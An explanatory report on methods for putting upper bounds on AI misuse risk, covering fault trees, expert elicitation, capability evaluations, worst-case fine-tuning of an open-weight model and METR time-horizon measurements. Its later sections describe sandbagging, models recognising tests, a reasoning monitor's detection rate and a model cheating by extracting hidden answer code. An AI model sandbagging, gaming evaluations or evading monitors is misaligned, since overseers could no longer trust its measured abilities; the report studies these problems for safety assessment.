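This claim counts every successful attack in which criminals use the model, including attacks that would have succeeded without it. A developer may prefer to claim only that its model adds little risk, like the one in Clymer's example. It then has to subtract a lower bound on the risk that exists anyway from its upper bound on the total, as Ha-Duong and his colleagues did with the known causes of lung cancer. Suppose criminals would cause between one and three shutdowns a year without the model, and at most four with it. The model might then add as many as three a year, because there might have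 been only one without it.

### From threat models to chains of steps

Murray and colleagues describe cyberattacks by actor, target and method. Their categories allow 560 combinations, which they narrow to a small set by dropping implausible ones and favouring kinds of attack that have happened before. This set can show where AI helps attackers most, but in a bounding analysis, any combination the analyst drops counts as zero risk. It is safer to merge a minor combination into a worse one than to drop it. For instance, the company can treat amateurs who attack hospitals as professional gangs, as long as it adds the amateurs' attempts to the gangs' total.

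Two methods from nuclear safety, fault trees and event trees, help turn a threat model into steps. A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards to the combinations of events that could produce it. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a break-in, and works forwards, branching wherever a defence might succeed or fail. According to Jackson and colleagues, the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of both.

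The company draws a fault tree for a hospital. A gang must get into the network, take control of the systems that staff depend on, and keep them down long enough to disrupt care. It can get in with a stolen password or through a software flaw. If the password route works with a probability of at most 0.2 and the software flaw with a probability of at most 0.1, the probability that the gang gets in is at most 0.3.

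Murray and colleagues use a different formula for alternative routes, 1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.1), which gives 0.28. This is exact if success on one route is independent of success on the other. But if the flaws are mostly in hospitals with good passwords, the two routes work against different hospitals and the true figure can reach 0.3. Adding the two probabilities gives a valid bound in either case.

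Each step in the chain must be necessary for the harm. Murray and colleagues leave out steps that would merely help the attacker, and this rule is essential in a bounding analysis. If the company added a step in which the gang recruits a hospital employee, with a probability of 0.5, the calculated risk would halve, even though a gang can succeed without an employee's help.

How finely to divide the chain is a matter of judgement. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with tests. However, Murray and colleagues observe that an expert who estimates a broad step may allow for routes that a detailed diagram omits. For example, "getting into the network" includes methods that would be missed if the diagram listed only known ones, such as "stealing a password". Many of the experts at the 2026 workshop doubted that the available data justified very detailed models. For a bound, it makes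 sense to stop dividing once there is good evidence about a step as a whole.

Some risks do not form a chain of steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps six risks from a hazard to an event and then to its consequences. A biological weapon fits this pattern well. The hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is a release, and the consequence is mass injury and death. But Chin also describes non-linear pathways, in which small failures make one another worse. In a tightly run global supply chain, for example, a minor disruption could spread and grow until the system collapses. No single step has to succeed for the harm to happen, so the analyst has no fixed sequence of probabilities to multiply. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse harms such as disruption of the labour market.

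### A value for each step

Evidence for a step can come from experiments, records of past incidents or expert judgement. The analyst has to know whether each piece of evidence might lead to an overestimate or an underestimate. Clymer and colleagues make this explicit for tests of safeguards, in which a red team tries to get forbidden help from the assistant. They claim separately that the red team is more competent on average than the novices it stands in for, and that the safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in the released product. If either claim is false, the test may make the released safeguards look better than they are, which would make the risk value too low.

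Suppose the company finds that criminals tried to shut down ten hospitals last year. Next year's number could be higher, because a useful model could attract more gangs and let each gang work faster. Murray and colleagues therefore estimate the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker separately. The company sets its upper bound at five gangs making four attempts each, or 20 attempts in all. The model's capabilities are harder to bound, since a model that fails a test might have passed with better elicitation.

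Where data are lacking, analysts ask experts. Murray and colleagues rank the tasks in a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, by difficulty. They then ask experts to suppose that a given task is the hardest a model can do and to estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with that model would be to complete a certain step. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then answer again, and the researchers combine the second set of answers.

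A bounding analysis needs the highest plausible value from this exercise, not the best guess. Even that value has a stated chance of being too low. If an expert is 80% confident in a range, they see a 20% chance that the true value lies outside it, and all of that 20% could be above the range.

Experts also disagree. Suppose three experts put the highest plausible value for the gang's last step at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.4. Their average is about 0.18, less than half of what one of them considers possible. Using 0.4 is safer but lets a single pessimist determine the result. Before choosing, the analyst should use the discussion round to find out whether the pessimist knows something the others don't.

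Jackson and colleagues suggest that analysts rely on experts partly because existing tests do not measure what a risk model needs. They also report that few people understand both AI and a field such as biology well enough to give meaningful estimates. The work is also slow, and Murray and colleagues needed up to a month of part-time effort from each expert for one risk model. In a small check of their cybersecurity estimates, they secretly altered three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests he was paying attention and could spot a wrong figure, but it is one person's judgement and does not show that the other nine were right.

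Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts. When they based its estimates on two benchmarks of similar abilities, the results differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. This suggests that the estimates are consistent, but they could still share the same error. Jackson and colleagues also see a problem of circularity, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risks are in question.

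### Combining the values

The company settles on upper bounds of 0.3 for getting into the network, 0.2 for taking control of the systems and 0.1 for keeping them down. Call these three events *A*, *B* and *C*. The probability that all of them happen in one attempt is

P(*A* and *B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) × P(*C* given *A* and *B*).

The words "given *A*" mean that the 0.2 must apply to gangs that have already got into the network, and the 0.1 to gangs that have also taken control. If they do, the probability that an attempt succeeds is at most 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.006. With at most 20 attempts a year, the bound is 0.12 shutdowns a year, or about one every eight years.

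Now suppose each of the three values is the probability of a step across all gangs, whether or not they completed the earlier steps. The company might have got the 0.1 by giving testers of every skill level control of a copy of a hospital's systems and finding that a tenth of them could keep the systems down. Gangs that take control by themselves are likely to be more skilled than average. Out of 100 attempts, ten might come from a highly skilled gang that succeeds at every step. Another ten might get in and take control but fail to keep the systems down, and ten more might get in but go no further. The separate probabilities are still 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but ten attempts in 100 succeed, rather than the 0.6 in 100 that multiplying the three values gives.

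With only the separate probabilities, the analyst can say no more than that the whole chain is at most as likely as its least likely step:

P(*A* and *B* and *C*) ≤ the smallest of P(*A*), P(*B*) and P(*C*).

The smallest value here is 0.1, which gives two shutdowns a year. The table also includes an intermediate case, where the company has the right kind of evidence for the second step but not the third.

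| What the values describe | Bound for one attempt | Bound for 20 attempts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Each value applies to gangs that completed the earlier steps | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006 | 0.12 |
| The 0.2 applies to gangs that got in, but the 0.1 applies to all gangs | The smaller of 0.3 × 0.2 and 0.1 = 0.06 | 1.2 |
| Each value applies to all gangs | The smallest of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 = 0.1 | 2 |

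The same three numbers therefore give results that differ by a factor of nearly 17. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, usually without justification. They expect an AI model's abilities to rise together, so a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it from defenders. Measuring every such link is impractical because five parameters form ten pairs and ten parameters form 45. Jackson and colleagues consider this a strong argument for keeping risk models small.

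Murray and colleagues estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have succeeded, as the product rule requires. They arrange the steps in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which probabilities depend on which. This lets an analyst add a common cause, such as the attacker's skill, that affects several steps. They expect more people to attempt easier attacks, but they do not model this link between the chance of success and the number of attackers.

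That link can make a calculation too low even when both averages are right. Suppose it is equally likely that the model helps gangs a lot or hardly at all. If it helps a lot, there are 36 attempts a year and each succeeds with probability 0.011. If it hardly helps, there are four attempts a year and each succeeds with probability 0.001. Multiplying the average number of attempts, 20, by the average probability, 0.006, gives 0.12 shutdowns a year, but the true average is 0.2. The company avoids this error only if 20 is a real maximum.

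### How sure is the result?

The true probability of a step could exceed its bound. If the chance of this is 5% for each of the three steps, the chance that it happens for at least one of them is at most 5% + 5% + 5%, or 15%. All three bounds therefore hold with at least 85% confidence, even if the errors are related. If the errors were independent, the figure would be 0.95³, or about 86%.

Confidence falls as the chain gets longer. If each of ten values has a 5% chance of error, the analyst can guarantee only 50% confidence in the result. To keep 95% confidence in a chain of three, the analyst must keep each value's chance of error to about 1.7% or less. Few experts can tell a 1.7% chance from a 5% chance when they have little data.

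The company's claim is about an average over everything that might happen, including the cases where a bound fails. In those cases, the only limit on the number of shutdowns is the 20 attempts. If all 20 succeeded, the average could be as high as 0.85 × 0.12 + 0.15 × 20, or about 3.1 shutdowns a year. That figure is far too pessimistic, since a value slightly above its bound would not make every attack succeed. But 85% confidence in a bound of 0.12 is not enough to show that the average is below 0.5 without some limit on how far off the company's values could be.

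To avoid piling up pessimistic values, Murray and colleagues run the calculation many times with values drawn at random, much as reactor engineers do. They draw the values from ranges that experts think plausible. An analyst can then report a high percentile of the results of this Monte Carlo simulation. Each run takes all its values from the same expert, which preserves any tendency for an expert who is pessimistic about one step to be pessimistic about the others. The ranges describe uncertainty about average values, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this probably understates the risk when a few extreme events cause most of the harm. They recommend modelling those events separately.

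### Comparing the total and keeping it valid

The company also has to count attacks on other services. Its bounds are 0.12 shutdowns a year for hospitals, 0.2 for water companies and 0.1 for ambulance dispatch. The total is at most the sum over all scenarios:

total risk ≤ risk from scenario 1 + risk from scenario 2 + …

An attack that shuts down a hospital and its ambulances may appear twice in the sum, but this only makes the total too high. The company's total is 0.42, which is below the agreed limit of 0.5. Comparing each scenario with 0.5 separately would be wrong, because ten scenarios at 0.12 each would all pass even though they add up to 1.2.

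If the company has only the separate probabilities of the hospital steps, the bound for hospitals alone is 2 and the claim fails. The company would next look for evidence of how often gangs that already control a hospital's systems manage to keep them down.

A bound calculated today can be out of date next month. Clymer and colleagues therefore allow for the time a developer needs to respond, which they set at one month for illustration. The developer must show that the risk will stay below the threshold for the coming month, even if the safeguards suddenly stop working. In the example, a new trick for getting past the safeguards could double the number of attempts against all three services before the company responds, raising the total from 0.42 to 0.84. The company would have to find a way to respond faster or otherwise reduce the risk before it could rely on the argument.

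The company also has to list its validity conditions. The limit of 20 attempts might depend on checking customers' identities and on nobody stealing a copy of the model, and the step values might depend on hospitals keeping their current defences. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording every assumption with its evidence and the analyst's confidence in it. Participants in their workshop generally thought that new evidence should prompt a review, and that a fixed timetable was not enough. For example, the release of a much more capable model or a new kind of attack would prompt a review.

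### When a scenario is missing

The sum covers only the scenarios on the list, so a missing scenario counts as zero. Suppose criminals could also use the model to attack a software supplier that serves hundreds of hospitals, causing 0.3 shutdowns a year. If the risks on the list are as high as their bounds, the true total is 0.72, but the company still calculates 0.42. More careful work on hospitals, water companies and ambulances would not reveal the error.

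Jackson and colleagues report a concern from the workshop that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds, because they cover only part of what could go wrong. A lower bound can help decide which defence to strengthen first, but it can't show that a risk is below a threshold. A total that includes cautious values for some scenarios and nothing for the rest is even harder to interpret, because it may be too high or too low.

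Clymer and colleagues therefore treat completeness as a separate claim. The developer in their example has to show that the assistant can cause the harm only by helping novices along one particular pathway. In physics, Giddings and Mangano could cover every case by dividing the possible theories according to a single distance. An AI developer can sometimes divide the cases in a similar way. For example, every criminal who uses the model does so either through the company's service or with a copy from elsewhere, whatever the target. These two categories cover every case, but each is so broad that it is hard to give it a useful number.

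Another option is to include an allowance for unknown routes, which engineers call a leak term. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this term is important and that they may have missed some routes, but they set it to zero, the least conservative value possible, to keep their first version simple.

#### Writing the missing scenarios

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to make the list longer. They sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. They aim to move events from the third group into the second so that analysts can estimate them before they happen.

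Their model is an exercise for American insurers. The government's terrorism insurance programme describes an attack that has never taken place, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. It specifies the street corner, the time of day, the amount of material and the wind. Insurers then have to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' medical costs. Because the scenario is so specific, they can look up which buildings and employers they insure in the area.

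Carpenter and colleagues want to do this repeatedly for AI. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, with at least one point where a different action would have prevented it. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. An agency adds the result to its estimates for events that have already occurred, publishes the total, and commissions another story.

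A mathematical model supports the idea. Let *λ* be the yearly frequency of an imagined catastrophe, *ξ* the average loss when it happens, and *π* the share of this risk that an analyst would notice without organised speculation. The analyst then misses (1 − *π*) × *λ* × *ξ* of expected loss a year. In an invented example, a catastrophe that happens once in 50 years and costs $10 billion has an expected cost of $200 million a year. An analyst who notices a quarter of that risk misses $150 million a year.

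This result follows almost directly from the assumption that unaided analysts notice only part of the risk. The model also assumes that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero, which nobody can check for events that have never happened. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that trying the process is the best way to find out whether it is useful.

Keeping the writers and underwriters separate is sensible because a vivid story can seem more likely than it is, and people who have spent weeks writing one may not be the best judges of its probability. Underwriters who didn't write it can more easily call it far-fetched. This helps only if they judge extreme events well, and Carpenter and colleagues also consider the case in which the underwriters are themselves too anxious.

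The authors acknowledge other limits to the process. Writers may keep returning to familiar or dramatic ideas, although a varied team would help. The basic model treats catastrophes as independent, but a real power grid failure could spread to transport and finance. An AI system with harmful aims might also avoid the scenarios people have prepared for, so the authors suggest keeping some secret.

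The main difficulty in a bounding analysis is knowing when the list of scenarios is long enough. Carpenter and colleagues would stop when another round is expected to cost more than it is worth, but scenarios may still be missing at that point, and their estimate excludes any that nobody has imagined. A company that used their method could therefore claim that the scenarios on its list stay below 0.5 shutdowns a year, but it would need a separate argument to claim the same for the model's total risk.

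## Can tests on an existing model show the most it could do?

Tests alone cannot show the most an existing model could do, because they only measure how it performed for one group of people with one set of tools. To get an upper bound from failed tests, evaluators have to argue that nobody else could get much more out of the model. This argument is stronger if the evaluators have advantages that real users lack, or if the model fails even at easy tasks that the harmful task depends on. But the argument requires tasks that the model fails, and by June 2026 evaluators were running short of them.

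### What a failure can mean

The company in the hospital example needs an upper bound on how often a gang that uses its model completes each step of an attack. Suppose it gives the model a copy of a hospital's software with a known flaw. If the model finds the flaw, the company knows that it can, but a failure supports an upper bound only if the model failed because it lacks the skill. The model may instead have refused to help, or recognised the test and deliberately done badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The evaluators may also have written a poor prompt or left out a tool, or the test itself may be faulty.

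Poor elicitation can hide most of a model's ability at a task. Barnett and Thiergart cite CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and passes results back to it. With the new scaffold, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

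Faulty tests usually have a smaller effect. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and got 2 hours 42 minutes. Its staff then reviewed failed attempts and found problems with seven tasks, such as unclear instructions or a need for tools the model lacked. Without those tasks, the estimate rose to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR warns that this correction is biased because its staff looked for faults only in tasks the model had failed. The bias is cautious for an upper bound because it raises the estimate.

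Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot set upper bounds on ability. They know of no principled way to tell whether evaluators have drawn out everything a model can do. A model can also learn from material in its prompt, so one that narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous task might complete the whole task once a user supplies what is missing.

Failed tests do not prove a bound on their own, but a bounding analysis always adds assumptions to its data. The collider physicists did this when they used data on iron in place of data on gold. An evaluator who wants a bound has to defend an assumption about how much more other people could get the model to do.

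### Advantages for the evaluators

For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart accept part of this reply. Evaluators don't have to find everything a model can do, as long as they get more out of it than criminals could. A developer can help by giving them a version that has not learned to refuse dangerous requests, or by letting them train the model further on the dangerous task. If the evaluators still fail at the task, a criminal with the ordinary product should fail too.

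This advantage depends on protecting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone who steals them can do whatever the evaluators did. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but they may not match a hostile state with its own specialists, and they can't easily find out how good those specialists are. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could meet these conditions in principle, but current evaluations very probably miss important threats or abilities.

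Evaluators also have much less time than users. METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks. METR learned two days before sending OpenAI a preliminary report that a bug might have affected the version it was testing, and that it should ideally run the tests again. After a release, thousands of people can spend months looking for better ways to use a model, and the evaluators' special access has to make up for that difference.

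METR looked for signs that more effort would have helped. It tried two other scaffolds, including the one from OpenAI's Codex product, and both seemed to do worse than its usual one. It also let the model process up to 32 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, but saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. These results suggest that more of the same effort would not have raised the score much, but they do not rule out gains from a new method like Naptime, which improved results by changing how the model worked.

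These advantages help little if the danger is a model acting on its own. A criminal can use only the abilities that people know how to draw out, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model with harmful aims might use abilities its evaluators never found.

### The inability template

When a developer calls a model safe because it failed some tests, much of the reasoning usually goes unstated. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) spells out that reasoning for hacking risks. Its authors come from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and the AI Security Institute.

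Goemans and colleagues concentrate on the easiest threat models that could lead to serious harm. In their example, a person with technical skills but no security expertise looks for flaws in essential infrastructure. The developer claims that its model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker. They argue that a model that cannot help with the easiest serious attack is unlikely to help with a harder one.

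Goemans and colleagues choose capture-the-flag challenges as their proxy tasks, the harmless stand-ins for a real attack. In these challenges, the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. To decide which score would be worrying, the evaluators need to know how non-experts and apprentices do on the same challenges with only web search. They can then test people who use the model as an assistant, as well as the model working alone with tools, because a skilled user might build an automated attacker that outperforms any person chatting with the model.

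Evaluators must work harder to draw out a model's abilities when the threat model assumes a more sophisticated attacker. Modest elicitation may be enough if the attacker is an amateur. For a sophisticated attacker, Goemans and colleagues expect evaluators to add tools, train the model on relevant examples and keep improving the set-up until further work brings little gain. Independent reviewers should then read the records of individual attempts.

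Some attackers will still have resources that the evaluators lack, such as a state's private database of software flaws. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend a safety margin, in which the developer sets the threshold low enough that a somewhat better score in the real world would still not be dangerous. They don't say how large the margin should be. With GPT-4 Turbo, the evaluators would have needed to allow for a 14-fold improvement.

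A score just below the threshold is also weaker evidence of safety than a much lower one. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* explains that small doubts begin to matter near the threshold, such as whether the proxy tasks quite represent the real ones or whether the threshold is slightly too high.

Goemans and colleagues list many ways the template can fail, including some that come from people rather than models. Evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model does badly. Governments may keep attack methods secret, so the developer may not know which threat models to test. The template also treats each claim as either true or false, and it states its threshold in words because Goemans and colleagues believe that nobody can yet reliably connect test scores to a numerical risk. A developer who uses the template can therefore argue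 that the risk is acceptable, but would need further evidence to give a number like the company's 0.12 shutdowns a year.

A larger gap is that the tests bound only the risk from attacks that resemble known ones. For kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, the template relies on the developer to watch for them after release, revise the safety case and, in an emergency, take the model offline. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the harm might come too quickly for this, and that developers have strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

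### When failing an easy task rules out a hard one

Proxy tasks give the firmest bound when the harmful task cannot succeed without them. If every successful attack *H* requires the model to complete an easier task *E*, then

P(*H*) ≤ P(*E*).

HonestCyberEval shows the model where to look for a flaw. A test like this can supply such a bound for the hospital example, provided that a gang can get into the network only if the model finds a flaw in a particular program.

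Many proxy tasks do not have this relationship to the real task. Goemans and colleagues require only that performance on the proxy correlates with the dangerous ability, and a correlation does not put a bound on that ability. For example, people who are bad at mental arithmetic tend to be bad at accounting, but one of them could still be an excellent accountant by using a spreadsheet.

Even a task that looks necessary may be avoidable. A gang could buy details of the flaw from another criminal and use the model only to write the attack. The evaluators' result would still be correct, but the attack would no longer require the model to have the ability they tested.

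Evaluators can also be wrong about which task is easier. They usually judge difficulty by what people find hard, which may not be what models find hard. A test can also make an easy task harder, for example by setting a short time limit that no real attacker would face. Evaluators can check for these errors by confirming that models that succeed at the hard task also succeed at the easy one, but this check is impossible until a model has done the hard task.

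Barnett and Thiergart disagree with METR about how test results usually compare with real-world performance. Barnett and Thiergart think models might do much better outside the test, because users can try approaches the evaluators did not. METR has found that agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) rarely do as well in real settings as on its benchmarks. It mentions agents that could solve many hour-long programming tasks but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. In November 2025, METR therefore treated its benchmark results as rough upper bounds on real-world ability.

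METR's evidence applies well to ordinary work, which is messier than a benchmark and gives a model more chances to go wrong. It applies less well to misuse, because an attacker can choose targets that suit the model. The average gap between benchmarks and real work may not hold for those targets.

### What a run of failures is worth

Even a well-designed test leaves some uncertainty from chance, as in the red-team example with 520 attempts. Suppose a model succeeds with probability *p* each time and the attempts are independent. The probability that it fails all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

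(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

When *p* is small, the left side is close to e^(−*np*), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/*n*. This is the same 3 that Kent needed for 95% confidence in the lunar bounds. After 100 failures and no successes, the bound is about 3%, and after 1,000 it is about 0.3%. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, evaluators would need about 30,000 failures in a row.

Long tasks seldom allow many attempts. METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on two software projects that it thought would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The model failed both of its attempts at each project, and an early version failed three more at each. The approximation is poor for so few attempts, but the exact formula shows that five failures at a project can't rule out a success rate as high as 45%, even if we count the early version as the same model.

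A low success rate can also be less reassuring than it seems, because attackers can try again. If the true success rate were at the upper bound set by 100 failures, an attacker who made 100 more independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters little if one failed attempt alerts the victim, but if the attacker is searching a copy of some software on their own computer, each failure uses only computing time.

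Independence is often doubtful. Suppose the 100 attempts are ten tries at each of ten tasks. A model that fails a task once will probably fail it again for the same reason, so repeating it adds little information about other tasks. If the repeats add none, the evaluators have only ten results, and the bound on the share of similar tasks that the model can do is 26%.

The formula also applies only to attempts like those in the test. If GPT-4 Turbo's original 5% success rate had come from five successes in 100 independent attempts, the equivalent calculation would have put its true rate below about 10%. That would have been correct for the old scaffold, but with the new one the rate was 71%. Running the old test 10,000 times would only have given a more precise estimate of the rate with the old scaffold.

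### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI faced a particularly difficult case in August 2025, when it was preparing to release gpt-oss as an open-weight model. Anyone can download such a model and train it further, and the developer cannot take it back. OpenAI had confirmed that the default model stayed below its "High" thresholds for biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement abilities, but this showed little about what an attacker could turn the model into.

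In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore acted as the attacker. They trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and to become as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then tested the result. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's most effective training methods, which most real attackers would not have.

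One set of questions about creating biological threats shows why the extra training was necessary. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above 20%, the researchers' approximate figure for human experts.

The researchers compared the trained model with o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had judged below High. In biology, High means a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The trained model beat o3 by one point on one of four OpenAI biology tests and did worse on the other three. On further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the two were about equal on average. In hacking, the trained model scored below o3, and the extra training had little effect. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological abilities available to the public but would not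 significantly advance the frontier.

They also considered an attacker who keeps trying. They fitted a curve to their results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges. They thought a well-funded group could afford this when searching public code for flaws, but that so many attempts would probably deter someone who had to stay hidden on a live system.

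The argument is that the trained model is no more capable than o3, and that o3 is below High. The first claim is uncertain because the researchers may not have brought out the most the model could do. They acknowledge that their training data were limited and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. They also used simple tools and did not try to restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

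The second comparison had little room for error in biology. METR (2025), which reviewed the methods before the release, noted that o3 had beaten the expert level on three of four biology tests. The fourth, ProtocolQA, tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures, and METR thought it could largely decide whether a model counted as High. o3 also scored below the experts on a newer test of laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not reveal them or the reasons for them, so outsiders cannot calculate the safety margin.

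METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR considered all six of its urgent recommendations at least partly addressed. But OpenAI had asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR about attackers with more resources than the study assumed. The threat model excluded, for example, the possibility that a biology company might retrain the model extensively for legitimate research and publish the result, which others could then misuse.

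The study gives a worst-case scenario for one kind of attacker using 2025 methods. This is much better evidence than a test of the released version alone. The scenario isn't a permanent upper bound, because the weights will still be available when training methods have improved.

### Models that recognise a test

The extra training that Wallace and colleagues used also provides some protection against sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues explain that training a model on successful examples of a task should make it hard for the model to keep hiding an ability it already has. Barnett and Thiergart reply that this works only where people can supply the examples. People can't write examples of a kind of attack that no human has discovered.

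METR looks instead at the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of this reasoning helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR examined 81 records from two versions of the model and found no sign of sandbagging. Part of this work used an automated monitor that had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier trial.

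METR calls this evidence weak. It expects that such models can easily recognise its tests, and it is not sure that sandbagging would leave visible traces. It also relied on OpenAI's assurance, which it did not check independently, that training had not directly pushed the model to hide its reasoning. METR was reassured mainly because the result matched the trend from earlier models and the model was too unreliable to carry out a sophisticated deception. The second reason will become weaker as models improve.

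### Running out of failures

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on well over 100 tasks of different lengths and finding the length at which the curve falls to 50%. That length is fairly clear if the model fails most of the long tasks. If it passes most of them, the curve crosses 50% near or beyond the length of the longest tasks tested, and a few results can change the estimate greatly.

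In November 2025, METR's tasks could still measure longer time horizons than that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. To see how long a horizon the tasks could measure, METR combined the best result by any model on each task into one hypothetical agent. The agent's horizon was about ten hours, nearly four times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the result in other ways. The table compares the two models, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where METR gave them.

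| How METR counted cheating | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 2.7 hours (1.3 to 5.8) | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Left out of the data | Not given | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| As success | 3.8 hours (upper end about 10) | Over 270 hours |

For the earlier model, the choice changed the estimate by about an hour. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it raised the estimate from a day and a half of work to what Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as nearly seven full-time weeks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

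Counting cheating as failure makes sense when scoring a benchmark, because the model did not do what the task required. But it could make an upper bound too low, since the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. The cautious choice is to count those attempts as successes, but this gives a figure far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure. Leaving them out removes the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

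Stricter supervision might reduce the cheating, and METR suspects that the wording of prompts and instructions affects it. Longer tasks would give the model more to fail at, but they take a lot of skilled work to prepare, and models keep improving in the meantime. Two skilled people would need 3,200 hours in total to each complete 50 new 32-hour tasks, just to establish how long the tasks take.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. This is a reasonable best estimate, but it is no longer an upper bound drawn from the model's own failures. It would be wrong if the model had departed from the trend in a way that those benchmarks did not reveal.

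## How can the risk of a model that has not been trained be bounded?

Developers can bound the abilities of a model they have not yet trained by testing an existing model and estimating the most that the next one could improve on it. This argument is strongest when the step between the models is small and the current model is far below the dangerous level. It is now hard to make for the most capable models because METR can no longer measure their abilities precisely, and any error in that measurement carries through to the forecast.

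### Moving in small steps

The company in the opening example had a model with a time horizon of four hours on hacking tasks, a threshold of 40 hours, and a bound of 32 hours for its next model. It could have reached that bound as follows. The measured four hours might be too low by a factor of two, so the company starts from eight. It limits the next training run to four times the effective compute of the last one. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms, so an algorithm that is twice as efficient doubles the effective compute of a run. Based on earlier models, the company assumes that a run of this size would at most quadruple the time horizon, which gives 32 hours. It then trains the model, tests it, and repeats the analysis before the next run.

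| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Measure the current model | The allowance for error covers anything the tests failed to draw out |
| Limit the next run's effective compute | The company can measure gains in efficiency as well as count calculations |
| Predict the new model's abilities pessimistically | Abilities grow with effective compute no faster than the company assumes |
| Keep a margin below the threshold | The margin covers later gains from better tools and further training |
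| Test again before going further | The test comes before the model can do harm, and the company stops if the result is bad |

Many developers' safety policies also assume that a model will show milder "precursor" abilities before it develops dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart consider this unjustified. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be smaller than expected, so a model could cross it between two tests. Both abilities may also appear together if they have a common cause. For example, a model that learns to keep track of a long plan might, in the same training run, become better at both finding flaws and exploiting them. A breakthrough in algorithms could also let a model skip the expected sequence.

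No known law rules out any of these failures. But the company only needs to limit what can happen in one step, not predict the whole path of AI progress, and surprises are less likely in a smaller step. METR reported in 2025 that agents had so far improved fairly smoothly. That is some evidence about the next step, but little evidence about a training method nobody has tried.

The final test makes up for some errors in the prediction. If the danger is misuse, the company can discover an unexpected ability after training and decide not to release the model. But the company has to rely on the prediction alone to guard against a loss of control during training or internal use.

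### Predicting training loss

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of a language model's training. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how poor those predictions are. Loss falls in a regular way as developers add data and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula for this, called a scaling law. With *p* parameters and *d* units of data, the loss is

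*L* = *E* + *A*/*p*ᵃ + *B*/*d*ᵇ.

*E* is the loss that would remain however large the model became. Developers estimate *E*, *A*, *B* and the two exponents from smaller models. The computation *c* is proportional to *p* × *d*, and if a developer divides it between parameters and data in the best way, then

*L* − *E* is proportional to *c*^(−*ab*/(*a* + *b*)).

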